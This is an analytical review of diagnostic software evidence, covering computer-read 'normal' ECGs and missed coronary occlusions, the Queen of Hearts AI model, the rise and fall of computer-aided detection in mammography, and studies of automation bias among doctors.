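Deutsch and colleagues collected 2,275 triage ECGs that GE's 12SL program had called "normal" or "otherwise normal". (The second label covers findings such as a slow but regular heartbeat.) Cardiologists who didn't know about the study read the same ECGs and disagreed with the computer on 74, none of which was a STEMI. The researchers also found from hospital records that no patient had a final diagnosis of STEMI or any other acute coronary syndrome, the broader term for a sudden shortage of blood to the heart. The NPV for STEMI was therefore 100%, with a lower confidence limit of 99.6%.

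*Safety and accuracy of the computer interpretation of normal ECGs at triage* (Langlois-Carbonneau, Dufresne and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,051 electrocardiograms that the same program had called normal at a single hospital. Emergency doctors agreed with the computer on 97.8% of them and cardiologists on 98.7%. Three patients' care changed in a way that mattered. Two went urgently to the catheterization laboratory, and one went to the resuscitation area and had an angiogram the next day. The researchers describe the probability of such a change as very low.

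Whether three in 1,051 is low enough is debatable. At that rate, a doctor looks at about 350 normal ECGs for each patient whose care changes, which is a lot of interruptions. But the department in Massachusetts sees about 8,000 people with chest pain a year. If 40% of them had normal readings, the care of about nine patients a year would change, with a confidence interval of three to 26.

One patient in this study illustrates the disagreement about definitions. McLaren's *Chest pain and computer ‘normal’ ECG. Wait for troponin?* retells the case of a 68-year-old woman whose ECG both the computer and a cardiologist had called normal. The emergency doctor had noticed some ST elevation, and the woman went for an urgent procedure after her troponin test came back positive. Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues called her final diagnosis of STEMI contentious because her first ECG did not meet the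 STEMI criteria. McLaren counts her as a patient whose blocked artery the computer missed.

The study could also have missed other patients like her. According to its abstract, the researchers looked up patients' outcomes when a doctor had disagreed with the computer. If the computer and both doctors had called an ECG normal, the researchers would probably not have learned of a later heart attack. Deutsch and colleagues did check every patient's records, but only for that one hospital visit.

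### Blocked arteries behind normal readings

The critics instead looked at patients who turned out to have a heart attack. McLaren (2024), in *Three patients with chest pain and “normal” ECGs*, describes a study of seven years of patients who needed emergency treatment after their hospital raised a STEMI alert. The computer had labeled the first ECG normal in 4% of these patients. Emergency doctors recognized about a third of these cases at the time.

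Two of the patients show how much the first reading of an ECG can matter. In one case, nobody spotted the signs on the first ECG, and a doctor saw the patient only after a troponin test came back high. That patient reached the catheterization laboratory 202 minutes after arrival, with a completely blocked artery. In the other, a doctor saw the signs and immediately asked for a second ECG, and the patient reached the laboratory in 44 minutes. The second patient's first troponin result was normal, so waiting for the blood test would not have been safe. A cardiologist had called both first ECGs normal. McLaren chose these cases for teaching, so they can't be used to estimate how common such patients are.

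The same problem limits the largest collection of these cases. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”* (Smith, Meyers and colleagues, 2025) describes 42 patients with a proven occlusion and at least one ECG that a conventional program had called normal. In 37 of them, the program called the first ECG normal. Most of the ECGs called normal had ST elevation too small to meet the STEMI criteria, but four did meet the criteria, so a normal reading does not always exclude even STEMI.

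Most of the cases came from a blog that Stephen Smith, an emergency doctor in Minneapolis, has run for many years. A case qualified only if Smith had recognized the occlusion on an ECG that the program had called normal. This is a reasonable way to prove that such ECGs exist, but it can't show how often a normal reading is wrong, because nobody counted the correct normal readings or the occlusions that Smith also missed.

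McLaren's 4% is a share of patients with a STEMI alert, not of normal ECGs. It leaves out people with a blocked artery whom the hospital admitted as NSTEMI and treated later. McLaren therefore argues that the true share of missed occlusions is higher, which seems likely because a normal first reading reduces the chance of a STEMI alert.

### Why an NPV of 100% does not settle it

The two sides' figures can both be right, despite appearing to conflict, because they measure different things. Deutsch and colleagues started with normal readings and checked how many came from patients with heart attacks, which gives the NPV. McLaren and colleagues started with patients who had heart attacks and checked how many had normal readings, which gives something close to 1 − sensitivity.

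Suppose 1% of triage patients have an occlusion, and the program gives a normal reading to 4% of patients with an occlusion and half of those without one. Out of 10,000 patients, 100 have an occlusion, and 4 of them get a normal reading, as do 4,950 of the others. The negative predictive value (NPV) is 4,950 / 4,954, or 99.92%. Among 2,275 normal readings we would expect about 1.8 occlusions, and a study of that size would find none about one time in six.

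The next table repeats the calculation for worse programs and for a lower prevalence. A program that calls the electrocardiogram normal for half of the patients with occlusions and half of those without is no better than tossing a coin.

| Patients with an occlusion | Occlusions called normal | NPV | Expected among 2,275 normal readings | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 99.92% | 1.8 | 16% |
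| 1% | 20% | 99.60% | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 50% (coin toss) | 99.00% | 22.8 | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 4% | 99.99% | 0.2 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 99.96% | 0.9 | 40% |
| 0.1% | 50% (coin toss) | 99.90% | 2.3 | 10% |

Classifying the electrocardiograms by coin toss would give an NPV of 99% or more in both groups, so a high NPV is weak evidence of high sensitivity. The finding of zero is more informative, but only if enough of the patients had an occlusion. At 1% prevalence it practically rules out a program that misses a fifth of occlusions, but at 0.1% it does not rule out a coin toss, which would miss half.

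Deutsch and colleagues did not collect the abnormal readings, so they cannot say how many heart attacks occurred among all their triage patients. They acknowledge that they could not estimate sensitivity, that the safety of waiting depends on sensitivity, and that their study does not directly address occlusions without ST elevation.

In a comment on McLaren's post, Smith argues that the patients' risk was too low for the study to support its conclusion. Smith's point is about heart attacks without an occlusion, which often leave the ECG normal. No program can find these on a normal tracing, so a few should have turned up among the 2,275 patients. None did, which suggests that heart attacks of any kind were rare in this group. That is plausible, since the patients' median age was 47 and the hospital also recorded ECGs for complaints such as fatigue and nausea. The absence of blocked arteries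 would not prove low risk by itself, because a very good program would also leave few of them among its normal readings.

Smith and colleagues' own figures imply that nearly 5% of US emergency visits for chest pain involve an occlusion. At that prevalence, if the program missed 4% of occlusions, about nine of the 2,275 normal readings would have come from patients who had one. Either these patients were at much lower risk, or the program misses fewer occlusions than McLaren's figure suggests, or the hospital sent some people home with an undiagnosed occlusion.

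To find the software's miss rate, researchers would have to follow up every triage patient, whether the reading was normal or abnormal, and count the occlusions in each group. Measuring a 4% miss rate to within two percentage points would take about 370 occlusions. If 1% of patients had occlusions, the study would need about 37,000 patients.

### Queen of Hearts

The critics also promote a different kind of program, a neural network called Queen of Hearts from the Slovak company Powerful Medical. Instead of following rules that a developer wrote, it learned from the ECGs of patients whose arteries or blood tests had shown whether they were having a heart attack. It is therefore meant to detect the occlusion rather than the STEMI pattern. Its input is a picture of an ordinary ECG.

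In the series, Queen of Hearts reported an occlusion on the first ECG of 34 of the 42 patients (81%). This is less impressive than it sounds because Smith chose the cases by recognizing the occlusions and, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA sees promise in new AI model for heart attack detection*, also trained the program. The researchers removed 17 patients whose ECGs were in the training data, but a program that learned from Smith should still do well on ECGs that Smith can read. The series included no healthy people, so it could not measure false alarms. Smith, Meyers and a third author, Powerful Medical co-founder Robert Herman, own shares in the company.

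A much larger test came in October 2025, from a registry of 1,032 patients at three US hospitals. Each had prompted an emergency call to the catheterization laboratory between 2020 and 2024. Researchers ran Queen of Hearts on the stored first ECGs, so its output played no part in the patients' care. UC Davis Health's *New study finds AI model improves heart attack detection* (2025) reports that 58% of the patients had a confirmed STEMI. The program identified 553 of these (92%) on the first ECG, while standard triage identified 427 (71%).

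The American College of Cardiology's *AI-Based ECG Analysis Significantly Improves STEMI Detection, Reduces False Activations* reports a fall in false alarms from 42% to 8% as its main result. It also gives a specificity of 81%, which would mean false alarms for 19% of the patients without a STEMI. The 8% is 34 false alarms among the 431 patients without a confirmed STEMI, but the 81% is 431 out of 531, and the study did not have 531 patients without a confirmed STEMI. Because these counts are inconsistent, the true false-alarm rate is unclear.

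The comparison with standard care is also lopsided because the registry included only patients with an emergency call. It therefore included every false alarm that doctors had raised, but none of the cases in which they had correctly decided not to raise one. It also left out people with a blocked artery who never set off a call, the group at issue in the dispute over normal readings.

Two other studies of activated patients, with the same restriction, found similar accuracy. In Sharkey, Herman and colleagues' *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, an AI model flagged 93.8% of heart attacks with a responsible blockage and cleared 79.7% of patients without a heart attack. All three shareholders were among that paper's authors. In *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial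 infarction*, the figures at one academic hospital were 89.2% and 72.9%. Powerful Medical (2025) publicized the registry results in a press release. Timothy Henry, who presented them, said studies of the model in actual use were still needed.

False alarms would matter more at triage, where most people have no blockage. In an earlier validation study, which Smith and colleagues cite, the program had a sensitivity of 66% at a specificity of 97.7%. The STEMI criteria had half that sensitivity at the same specificity. If 1% of triage patients had an occlusion, the program's PPV would be about 22%, which means between three and four false alarms for every correct one. That might be acceptable for a condition this dangerous, but it would bring back some of the interruptions that the proposal to wait is meant to remove.

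The FDA has nevertheless authorized the program for sale in the United States, as Yesil (2026) reported in September in *FDA clears AI to spot hidden heart attacks*.

### The DIFOCCULT-3 trial

None of these studies can show whether finding more occlusions helps patients. DIFOCCULT-3, a randomized trial in Turkey, is meant to test this. It enrolled 6,007 people with a suspected heart attack and randomly assigned the heart specialists to one of two approaches, so each patient got the approach of whichever team was on duty. One group used the usual division into STEMI and NSTEMI. The other actively looked for blocked arteries using AI-assisted ECG reading, bedside ultrasound and their own judgment. Any benefit could therefore come from the ultrasound or the extra attention as well as from the program. Everyone involved also knew which approach they were using.

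Aslanger and Aggul (2026), in *The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm*, reported on the 4,089 patients without clear ST elevation. Doctors who looked for occlusions found 63.7% of them. Doctors in the other group could use existing guideline criteria for high-risk NSTEMI, which identified only about 7%. The new approach had lower specificity (79.9% against 96.4%), so more people without a blocked artery would have had an urgent procedure. Some counts in the abstract do not match its percentages, so the exact values are uncertain, but the difference in sensitivity is far too large to result from these mismatches.

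Powerful Medical also announced in October 2025 that patients in the AI-assisted group had their arteries reopened sooner and had better short-term outcomes. These were secondary results; the main one, according to *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction*, is the combined rate of death and return to hospital within a year. The main result bears directly on the dispute about normal ECGs, because missing an occlusion without ST elevation matters much less if treating it sooner does not help. At the end of November 2026, Powerful Medical's *Detect Acute Heart Attacks with Queen of Hearts™ AI ECG* still listed the trial as active, with recruitment complete but without one-year results.

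## Mammography detection software from approval to routine use

Manufacturers of mammography software had to satisfy the FDA before they could sell it in the United States, whereas electrocardiogram programs spread through hospitals before anyone had tested them thoroughly. Researchers later linked more than two million American mammograms to cancer registries, so we can compare the evidence for approval with how the software performed in ordinary clinics.

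In breast screening, clinics X-ray women who have no symptoms, usually taking two images of each breast. About five in every 1,000 of them learn within a year that they have breast cancer. A radiologist studies the images and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Most recalled women turn out to be healthy, but some of them first need a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue for examination.

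When the FDA (1998) announced its approval of the first detection program, it estimated that US screening missed 20 cancers for every 80 it found. Radiologists had overlooked the signs in about half of the missed cases, and in the rest the cancer had looked harmless. Developers designed computer-aided detection (CAD) mainly to catch the signs that radiologists overlooked.

### How the programs found suspicious places

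The first product was ImageChecker, from R2 Technology in California. It scanned the X-ray film with a laser, searched the resulting digital image, and displayed the mammogram on a monitor with markers over the suspicious areas. CAD programs looked mainly for calcifications and masses. Calcifications are specks of calcium that appear as bright dots, and a tight cluster of them can be an early sign of cancer. A mass is a larger, denser area that may be a tumor.

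Manufacturers kept their exact algorithms secret, but the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) for a rival product, Second Look, outlines its steps. To find calcifications, the program intensified small bright spots, separated them from the background by comparing their brightness with that of the surrounding area, and analyzed their shapes. It then grouped the spots into clusters of more than three, with each spot within 3 millimeters of another.

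To find masses, Second Look used a coarser version of the image and a filter that emphasized bright, roughly round areas, and compared the size and shape of those areas with reference values. It then considered the candidates from all of a woman's images together and kept those most likely to be cancer. The radiologist received a printout with rectangles around calcifications and ellipses around masses.

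The programs did well in stand-alone tests. CancerNetwork's *CAD Accurate in Digital Images* reports that a computer-aided detection (CAD) system working from film marked 98% of calcifications and 86% of masses. It also made one false mark for every two normal images, or about two for each healthy woman. The system did better on calcifications than on masses, but only 15% to 20% of screening-detected cancers appear as calcifications, according to *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012).

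### The evidence for approval

R2 applied to the FDA in December 1997 and received approval in June 1998, according to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. The FDA relied on R2's own studies, which covered more than 40,000 mammograms, and on the advice of an expert panel. It announced that the program had increased the number of cancers radiologists detected from about 80 to almost 88 out of 100.

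*Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Warren Burhenne et al., 2000), published two years later, was one of the studies behind this claim. The researchers collected 427 earlier mammograms of women whose cancer was found on a later one. Panels of radiologists who did not know the outcome judged that 115 of these should have led to a recall. ImageChecker marked the cancer in 89 of the 115 (77%). To check for extra false alarms, the researchers compared recall rates before and after clinics installed the program. The rate went from 8.3% to 7.6%, which gave no sign of more false alarms.

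The researchers counted 427 cancers found and 115 missed, which gives the radiologists a sensitivity of 79%. It would have been 95% if they had also acted on the program's correct marks on 89 of the missed cancers, but no radiologist had used the program to find them. The study showed that the program could mark cancers correctly, but the benefit to patients depended on radiologists acting on its marks.

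The company behind Second Look tried to allow for this by starting with 377 mammograms that radiologists had read as normal or benign up to two years before the women's cancers were found. Three other radiologists then read them without knowing the outcome. In 177 cases, at least one of the three recommended more tests at the place where the cancer later appeared. The program marked 111 of these cancers (62.7%).

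The company then reduced the count of 111 correct marks to account for marks that a radiologist would dismiss. If all three panel members had spotted a cancer, a correct mark counted as one cancer found, but if only one of them had, it counted as a third. The marks therefore added up to 80.3 cancers. At most 306 cancers had been visible on the older mammograms, so the company estimated that the program would reduce misses by at least 26.2% (80.3 / 306).

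This calculation is careful and in some ways conservative, but the panel members looked at mammograms without computer marks. A radiologist using the program would have to pick out the correct mark from a great many false ones, and the calculation assumes that the false marks would not make this harder. The FDA still concluded that use of the program "led to" the reduction.

### Reading twice

The most influential early study with real patients took place at a breast center in Plano, Texas. Freer and Ulissey (2001) reported in *Screening mammography with computer-aided detection* that radiologists found 19.5% more cancers with CAD, while the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. The share of cancers found at an early stage rose from 73% to 78%, and the share of biopsies that found cancer stayed at 38%.

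In the study's sequential-reading design, one of two experienced radiologists read each mammogram without the program, then immediately looked again at the places it had marked. According to CancerNetwork, the radiologists found 41 cancers among the 12,860 women before seeing the marks, including 32 that the program also marked and nine that it missed. They found eight more only after seeing the marks, for a total of 49. About 154 extra women were recalled, or 19 for each extra cancer, which most doctors would probably consider worthwhile.

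In sequential reading, the same radiologist reads the same images before and after seeing the program's marks, so differences between patients or between doctors cannot explain the result. But the design favors the program. The radiologist has already recorded an opinion when the marks appear, and the second look is meant to add recalls, so the number of cancers found can stay the same or rise but cannot fall.

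The design also depends on the first look being as careful as it would be in a clinic without CAD. A radiologist who knows that the program will check the images afterward may search less thoroughly. Suppose the Plano radiologists would normally have found 45 of the 49 cancers but found only 41 because they searched less carefully. The study would then show a gain of eight cancers from the program, although clinics that bought it would gain only four. This could easily happen with calcifications, because the program marks nearly all of them and a radiologist might rely on it to find them.

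Being in a study can also make radiologists more cautious than usual. Second Look's manufacturer ran a sequential study in which ten radiologists read 3,946 mammograms. They recommended further tests or follow-up for 16.6% of the women before seeing the program's marks and 17.2% afterward, an increase the FDA called insignificant. But in the months before the study, the same radiologists had done so for only 13.3% of women. The FDA took this gap as evidence that radiologists' rates naturally vary by more than the program's effect. That may be right, but the study could also have changed how they read, which would make their unaided readings a poor measure of ordinary practice.

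### Payment and uptake

In 2001, three years after approval, clinics were still using computer-aided detection (CAD) software for less than 5% of US screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Around that time, Congress required Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, to cover CAD, and Medicare increased the payment in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare patients.

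Besides payment, the switch from film to digital mammography probably also encouraged clinics to adopt CAD, because they no longer had to scan films to use it. In 2002, the evidence still consisted mainly of tests on stored mammograms and a few studies with real patients, most of them done at a single center. By the time a large comparison from community clinics appeared in 2007, the software was already becoming standard.

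### Seven clinics before and after CAD

Joshua Fenton, a family medicine researcher at the University of California, Davis, led that comparison. His team studied 429,345 mammograms of 222,135 women at 43 facilities in Washington, Colorado and New Hampshire from 1998 to 2002. It used cancer registries to identify women diagnosed within a year of screening, so it could count missed cancers as well as detected ones. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during the study, all using ImageChecker.

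| | 36 facilities that never used CAD | 7 adopters, before CAD | 7 adopters, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 313,259 | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Specificity | 89.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Sensitivity | 83.7% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| PPV of a recall | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Women recalled | 11.2% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.3 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.20 |

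At the seven clinics that adopted the software, specificity and PPV fell and the biopsy rate rose by 19.7%. Each of these changes is unlikely to be due to chance. Sensitivity also rose, but the increase was small enough that it could be due to chance. For every 1,000 women screened, the clinics recalled 31 more women and performed about three more biopsies, but found about the same number of cancers.

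Fenton's team estimated that CAD led to 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found, compared with 19 extra recalls in Plano. Even the estimate of 157 seems generous to CAD, because it matches the result of assuming that the uncertain rise in sensitivity was real. The number of cancers the clinics actually found per 1,000 women would imply about 600 extra recalls for each additional cancer.

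The mix of cancers found also changed. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, rose from 28% to 37% of the total. DCIS often shows up as calcifications, which the programs were best at marking. Finding DCIS early can prevent an invasive cancer, but DCIS generally grows much more slowly, so finding more of it may save few lives. The detection rate for invasive cancer fell by 12%, although the drop could be due to chance.

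To measure overall accuracy, the team compared all mammograms read with and without CAD, adjusting for differences between the women, radiologists and facilities. The AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. Radiologists using CAD were therefore worse at telling women with cancer from women without it, rather than just recalling more women at the same level of skill. This comparison depends more on statistical adjustment than the before-and-after figures do, because it includes the 36 facilities that never used CAD.

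### Thousands of false marks for one cancer

A calculation by Lehman and colleagues helps explain why recalls rose. They assume the most optimistic view, that CAD lets radiologists find 20% more cancers. Radiologists find four or five cancers per 1,000 women without it, so a 20% improvement means about one more. The program also makes two to four false marks per woman, or 2,000 to 4,000 per 1,000 women. To find that extra cancer, the radiologist has to act on the mark that identifies it and dismiss thousands of others.

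Azavedo and colleagues cite a much lower ratio, 400 false marks for each correct one. Both ratios can be right, because the lower one includes every cancer that the program marks, even those the radiologist has already seen. Lehman and colleagues count only cancers that the radiologist would otherwise have missed, which are the only ones where the program makes a difference.

The software's false marks can raise recalls even when radiologists are careful. At the seven clinics in Fenton's study, recalls rose by 31 per 1,000 women, an increase of nearly a third. If false marks caused all of the additional recalls, radiologists acted on only about 1% of the false marks and correctly dismissed the other 99%.

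A radiologist who has seen many false marks has good reason to dismiss the next one, so even a program that marks 90% of cancers can be of little use in screening.

### Objections to the 2007 study

The results at the seven clinics were open to several criticisms. The clinics had used CAD for an average of only 18 months, so radiologists may still have been learning how much to trust it. Fenton's team repeated the analysis without the first three months at each clinic and got similar results, but radiologists may need longer than that to adjust. All the clinics used one product, and its manufacturer had updated it since 2002. Many clinics were also about to replace film with digital images.

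The facilities chose whether to adopt CAD. Before adopting it, the seven that did recalled a smaller share of women than the other facilities, so some of the later increase could have been a return toward the average. But their recall rate rose well past the average, to 13.2%, compared with 11.2% at the facilities that never used CAD. Other changes at the seven facilities could also have contributed.

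The most serious weakness was that only 156 women in the CAD group had cancer, so the true sensitivity with CAD could have been anywhere from about 77% to 89%. Fenton's team calculated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms to measure CAD's effect on sensitivity reliably.

Sensitivity can also understate the benefit of a program that finds cancers very early, because it counts only known cancers. Suppose radiologists screen 10,000 women and find 40 cancers, another 10 are diagnosed within a year, and 10 more stay hidden for longer. The researchers know about 50 cancers, so they calculate a sensitivity of 40 / 50, or 80%. If CAD reveals eight of the 10 that would have stayed hidden for longer, sensitivity becomes 48 / 58, or 83%. The radiologists have found 20% more cancers, but sensitivity has risen by only three points, much as it did at the seven clinics.

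The number of cancers found per 1,000 women does not have this problem. A 20% gain would have raised it from 4.15 to 4.98, but the clinics found 4.20. The confidence interval ran from 3.51 to 4.98, so the study could not quite rule out a gain as large as the one in Plano, and settling the question required more data.

### Larger studies and digital mammograms

Fenton's team published a much larger study in 2011. It covered more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women, taken at 90 facilities between 1998 and 2006, according to MDedge's *CAD software does not improve mammogram accuracy*. The larger sample and four more years of use weakened the objections about sample size and learning. Women whose clinics used CAD were again more likely to be recalled unnecessarily. Radiologists found cancers at a similar rate with or without the program, and the tumors were similar in size and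 stage.

According to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers suggested that radiologists in everyday practice may not follow the instructions as strictly as those in a study, which could help explain why earlier trials were more encouraging. The instructions require a complete reading before the marks appear, which takes time and discipline. A busy radiologist could look at the marks early and search the rest of the image less carefully.

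All of these mammograms were still on film, so Lehman and colleagues studied 625,625 digital screening examinations from 2003 to 2009. A total of 271 radiologists at 66 facilities had read 495,818 of them with CAD and 129,807 without it. The examinations came from 323,973 women, 3,159 of whom received a cancer diagnosis within a year.

Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations with or without CAD. After adjustment, the confidence interval for the difference in detection rate ran from about 16% fewer cancers with CAD to 15% more, so the study was large enough to show that a 20% gain was unlikely. Radiologists found somewhat more DCIS with CAD, 1.2 cases per 1,000 instead of 0.9, but did not find more invasive cancer.

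The researchers also accounted for the learning period more thoroughly than Fenton's first study had, by excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD. The results did not change.

However, the increase in false alarms had disappeared. Radiologists recalled 8.7% of women when they used CAD and 9.1% when they did not. They may have learned to ignore most of the marks, which would remove both the harm and the benefit. Lehman and colleagues mention a large reader study that fits this explanation, in which the marks had no overall influence on how radiologists read digital mammograms.

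More worryingly, the 107 radiologists who sometimes used CAD and sometimes didn't had a sensitivity of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. If this difference is real, CAD caused them to miss about six more cancers in every 100. This could happen if radiologists passed over cancers because the program had not marked them, a possibility that researchers have tested in experiments.

Lehman and colleagues call this a subgroup result and advise caution. These radiologists read 337,572 mammograms with CAD and 45,990 without it, and the upper end of the confidence interval was close to no difference. They also tended to use CAD at some sites and not at others, so the two groups of patients may have differed. Clinics could have used CAD more often for difficult mammograms, which would make it look worse than it was. The evidence for the main finding, that CAD brought no improvement, is much stronger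 than the evidence that it did harm.

### A better result in Britain

A randomized trial in England, CADET II, had more favorable results. European guidelines call for double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram independently. This finds 5% to 17% more cancers than single reading, according to Azavedo and colleagues, but breast radiologists are scarce. The trial tested whether one reader with CAD could do as well as two.

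In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), Gilbert and colleagues randomly assigned 31,057 women to double reading, single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD), or both, in a 1:1:28 ratio. Nearly all the women had their mammograms read both ways, so the two methods could be compared on the same images. Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers (87.7%), and one reader with CAD found 198 (87.2%). The single reader with CAD recalled slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%.

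Double reading and single reading with CAD both found 170 of the cancers. Double reading also found 29 that the single reader with CAD missed, but missed 28 that the single reader found. These add up to the total of 227, so the total excludes any cancer that both methods missed, and the true sensitivity of both must have been lower than reported. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* reports that the researchers acknowledged their sensitivity figures were too high because they did not yet have complete data on later cancers.

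CAD received a better verdict in the British trial mainly because it was tested as a replacement for a second reader, whereas the American studies tested whether it helped a radiologist who would otherwise work alone. In the British trial, CAD could therefore succeed without making anyone more accurate.

| Study | What researchers compared with CAD | Cancers found per 1,000, without and with CAD | Women recalled, without and with CAD |
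|---|---|---|---|
| Freer and Ulissey, 2001 | The same radiologist, moments earlier | 3.2 and 3.8 | 6.5% and 7.7% |
| Fenton's team, 2007 | The same clinics, before they had CAD | 4.15 and 4.20 | 10.1% and 13.2% |
| Lehman and colleagues, 2015 | Other mammograms from the same period | 4.10 and 4.06 | 9.1% and 8.7% |
| British trial, 2008 | Two readers of the same mammograms | 7.06 and 7.02 | 3.4% and 3.9% |

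This does not fully resolve the conflict. If two readers find more cancers than one, and one reader with CAD matches two, CAD ought to help a single reader. Gilbert and colleagues drew roughly this conclusion, but they did not report a single reader without CAD as a separate group. Their readers also knew they were in a trial and were unusually experienced. All had practiced for at least six years and read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, while radiologists who read 2,000 or fewer a year interpreted about half of the mammograms in Fenton's first study. Experienced readers may be better at dismissing false marks, and the British readers' low recall rates suggest that they were.

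In a review for a Swedish government agency, Azavedo and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that the two methods were equivalent. They found only four studies that met their criteria and judged three to be of low quality. The British trial was the best of the four, but its confidence interval allowed for a difference in sensitivity of about seven points either way. Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019), in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, report that replacing the second reader with CAD was unlikely to be cost-effective in Britain.

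### The end of the extra fee

By 2012, 83% of screening mammograms in the American network that Lehman and colleagues studied were digital and read with CAD. They estimated that the software cost the United States more than $400 million a year. Medicare paid about $7 per examination for CAD, and many private insurers paid over $20. Lehman and colleagues saw no justification for paying extra for a program that did not improve accuracy. Fenton, commenting on their study in MDedge's *Computer-aided detection fails to improve mammographic accuracy*, urged Congress to withdraw Medicare coverage of CAD.

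Clinics no longer receive a separate fee for using CAD. The billing codes that the insurer Aetna lists now describe a mammogram as including CAD "when performed", so a clinic bills for the same service whether or not it uses CAD. This change, which is close to what Lehman and colleagues recommended, removes the financial reward for using CAD, but clinics can still use it if they find it convenient.

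In February 2020 the FDA also moved ImageChecker out of the category that requires its most demanding form of approval. The rule that now applies, which Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)* reproduces, requires manufacturers to show that a CAD program improves readers' performance in the intended population when they follow the instructions. This standard is stricter than counting correct marks on old mammograms, but a manufacturer can meet it with a reader study. The rule's special controls cover only labeling and testing before sale, so they do not require anyone to measure whether radiologists in ordinary clinics follow the instructions or find more cancers.

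## How doctors responded when the software was wrong

ECG programs and mammography software depend on a doctor to catch their mistakes. Researchers have tested how well this works by running experiments and by searching patients' records for mistakes that nobody corrected.

The main concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a program's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research in aviation. It can lead to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a program's false output, as when a doctor prescribes a drug for a disease the program wrongly reported. An error of omission is missing a problem because the program did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a tumor with no mark on it. Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which five radiology societies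 call algorithmic aversion in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*.

A doctor who fails to correct the program's mistake might have misread the same test without the program. To tell whether automation bias was the cause, researchers have to compare readings of the same cases with and without the program's output.

### Experiments with electrocardiograms

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2003 randomized trial in which Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti made this comparison. Medical residents, who are doctors in training, read two equally difficult sets of ECGs, one with the computer's interpretation and one without. Two cardiologists decided when the computer was right.

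| | Residents correct without the computer's reading | Residents correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer right | 53% | 68% |
| Computer wrong | 57% | 48% |

A wrong computer reading lowered the residents' accuracy by nine percentage points. They misread 52% of the ECGs with it and 43% of the same ECGs without it, so they would probably have made most of these mistakes anyway.

The residents' accuracy rose 15 points when the computer was right and fell nine when it was wrong. A program with these effects would raise their average accuracy if it was right more than 37.5% of the time. At 88%, the rate Shah and Rubin found for heart rhythm, the average gain would be about 12 points. This rough calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. A hospital can benefit overall from a program that leaves some of its patients worse off.

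*The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions* (Hillson, Connelly and Liu, 1995) had found a similar mixture of help and harm. Forty primary care doctors in and around Minneapolis and St. Paul each read ten ECGs with short case descriptions, and half of them also received the computer's reports. The doctors with reports agreed more often with the patients' actual diagnoses and spent 15 seconds (25%) less on each ECG, but they were also more likely to agree with reports that were wrong. The reports for two of the ECGs included a false rhythm statement, and Lindow and colleagues report that only 24% and 10% of the doctors corrected them, or about five and two of the 20. Two ECGs are too few for a reliable rate, but the doctors probably saved some of the time by checking less.

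Novotny, Bond and colleagues ran a larger experiment at a Czech university hospital for *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, collecting 9,000 readings from 30 junior doctors. Half of the doctors were training in cardiology and half in other fields. Each read the same 100 ECGs three times, four weeks apart, once with no suggested diagnosis, once with one and once with four. The single suggestion was deliberately wrong for half of the ECGs. The cardiology trainees accepted 31% of the wrong suggestions and the other doctors accepted 42%, although that difference could be due to chance. Both groups accepted nearly 90% of the correct suggestions.

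So the doctors were not simply copying the program's suggestions. But a real program is right far more than half the time, and doctors used to such a program may be less suspicious of a wrong suggestion.

The doctors were most accurate overall when shown four suggestions, and Novotny and colleagues propose that ECG machines print several possible diagnoses. This seems sensible, since a single suggestion can keep a doctor from considering others. However, the four suggestions always included the right answer, so the doctors only had to pick it out, which is easier than making a diagnosis. A real program's list might not include the right answer.

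### When the reading is right but the treatment changes

Most of these studies measured whether a wrong report changed the doctor's reading of the ECG. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) also measured the doctor's choice of treatment. At teaching conferences, 105 residents heard a short case, took a handout from a concealed stack, read the ECG on it and chose a treatment. Some handouts included a false computer report of acute ischemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle.

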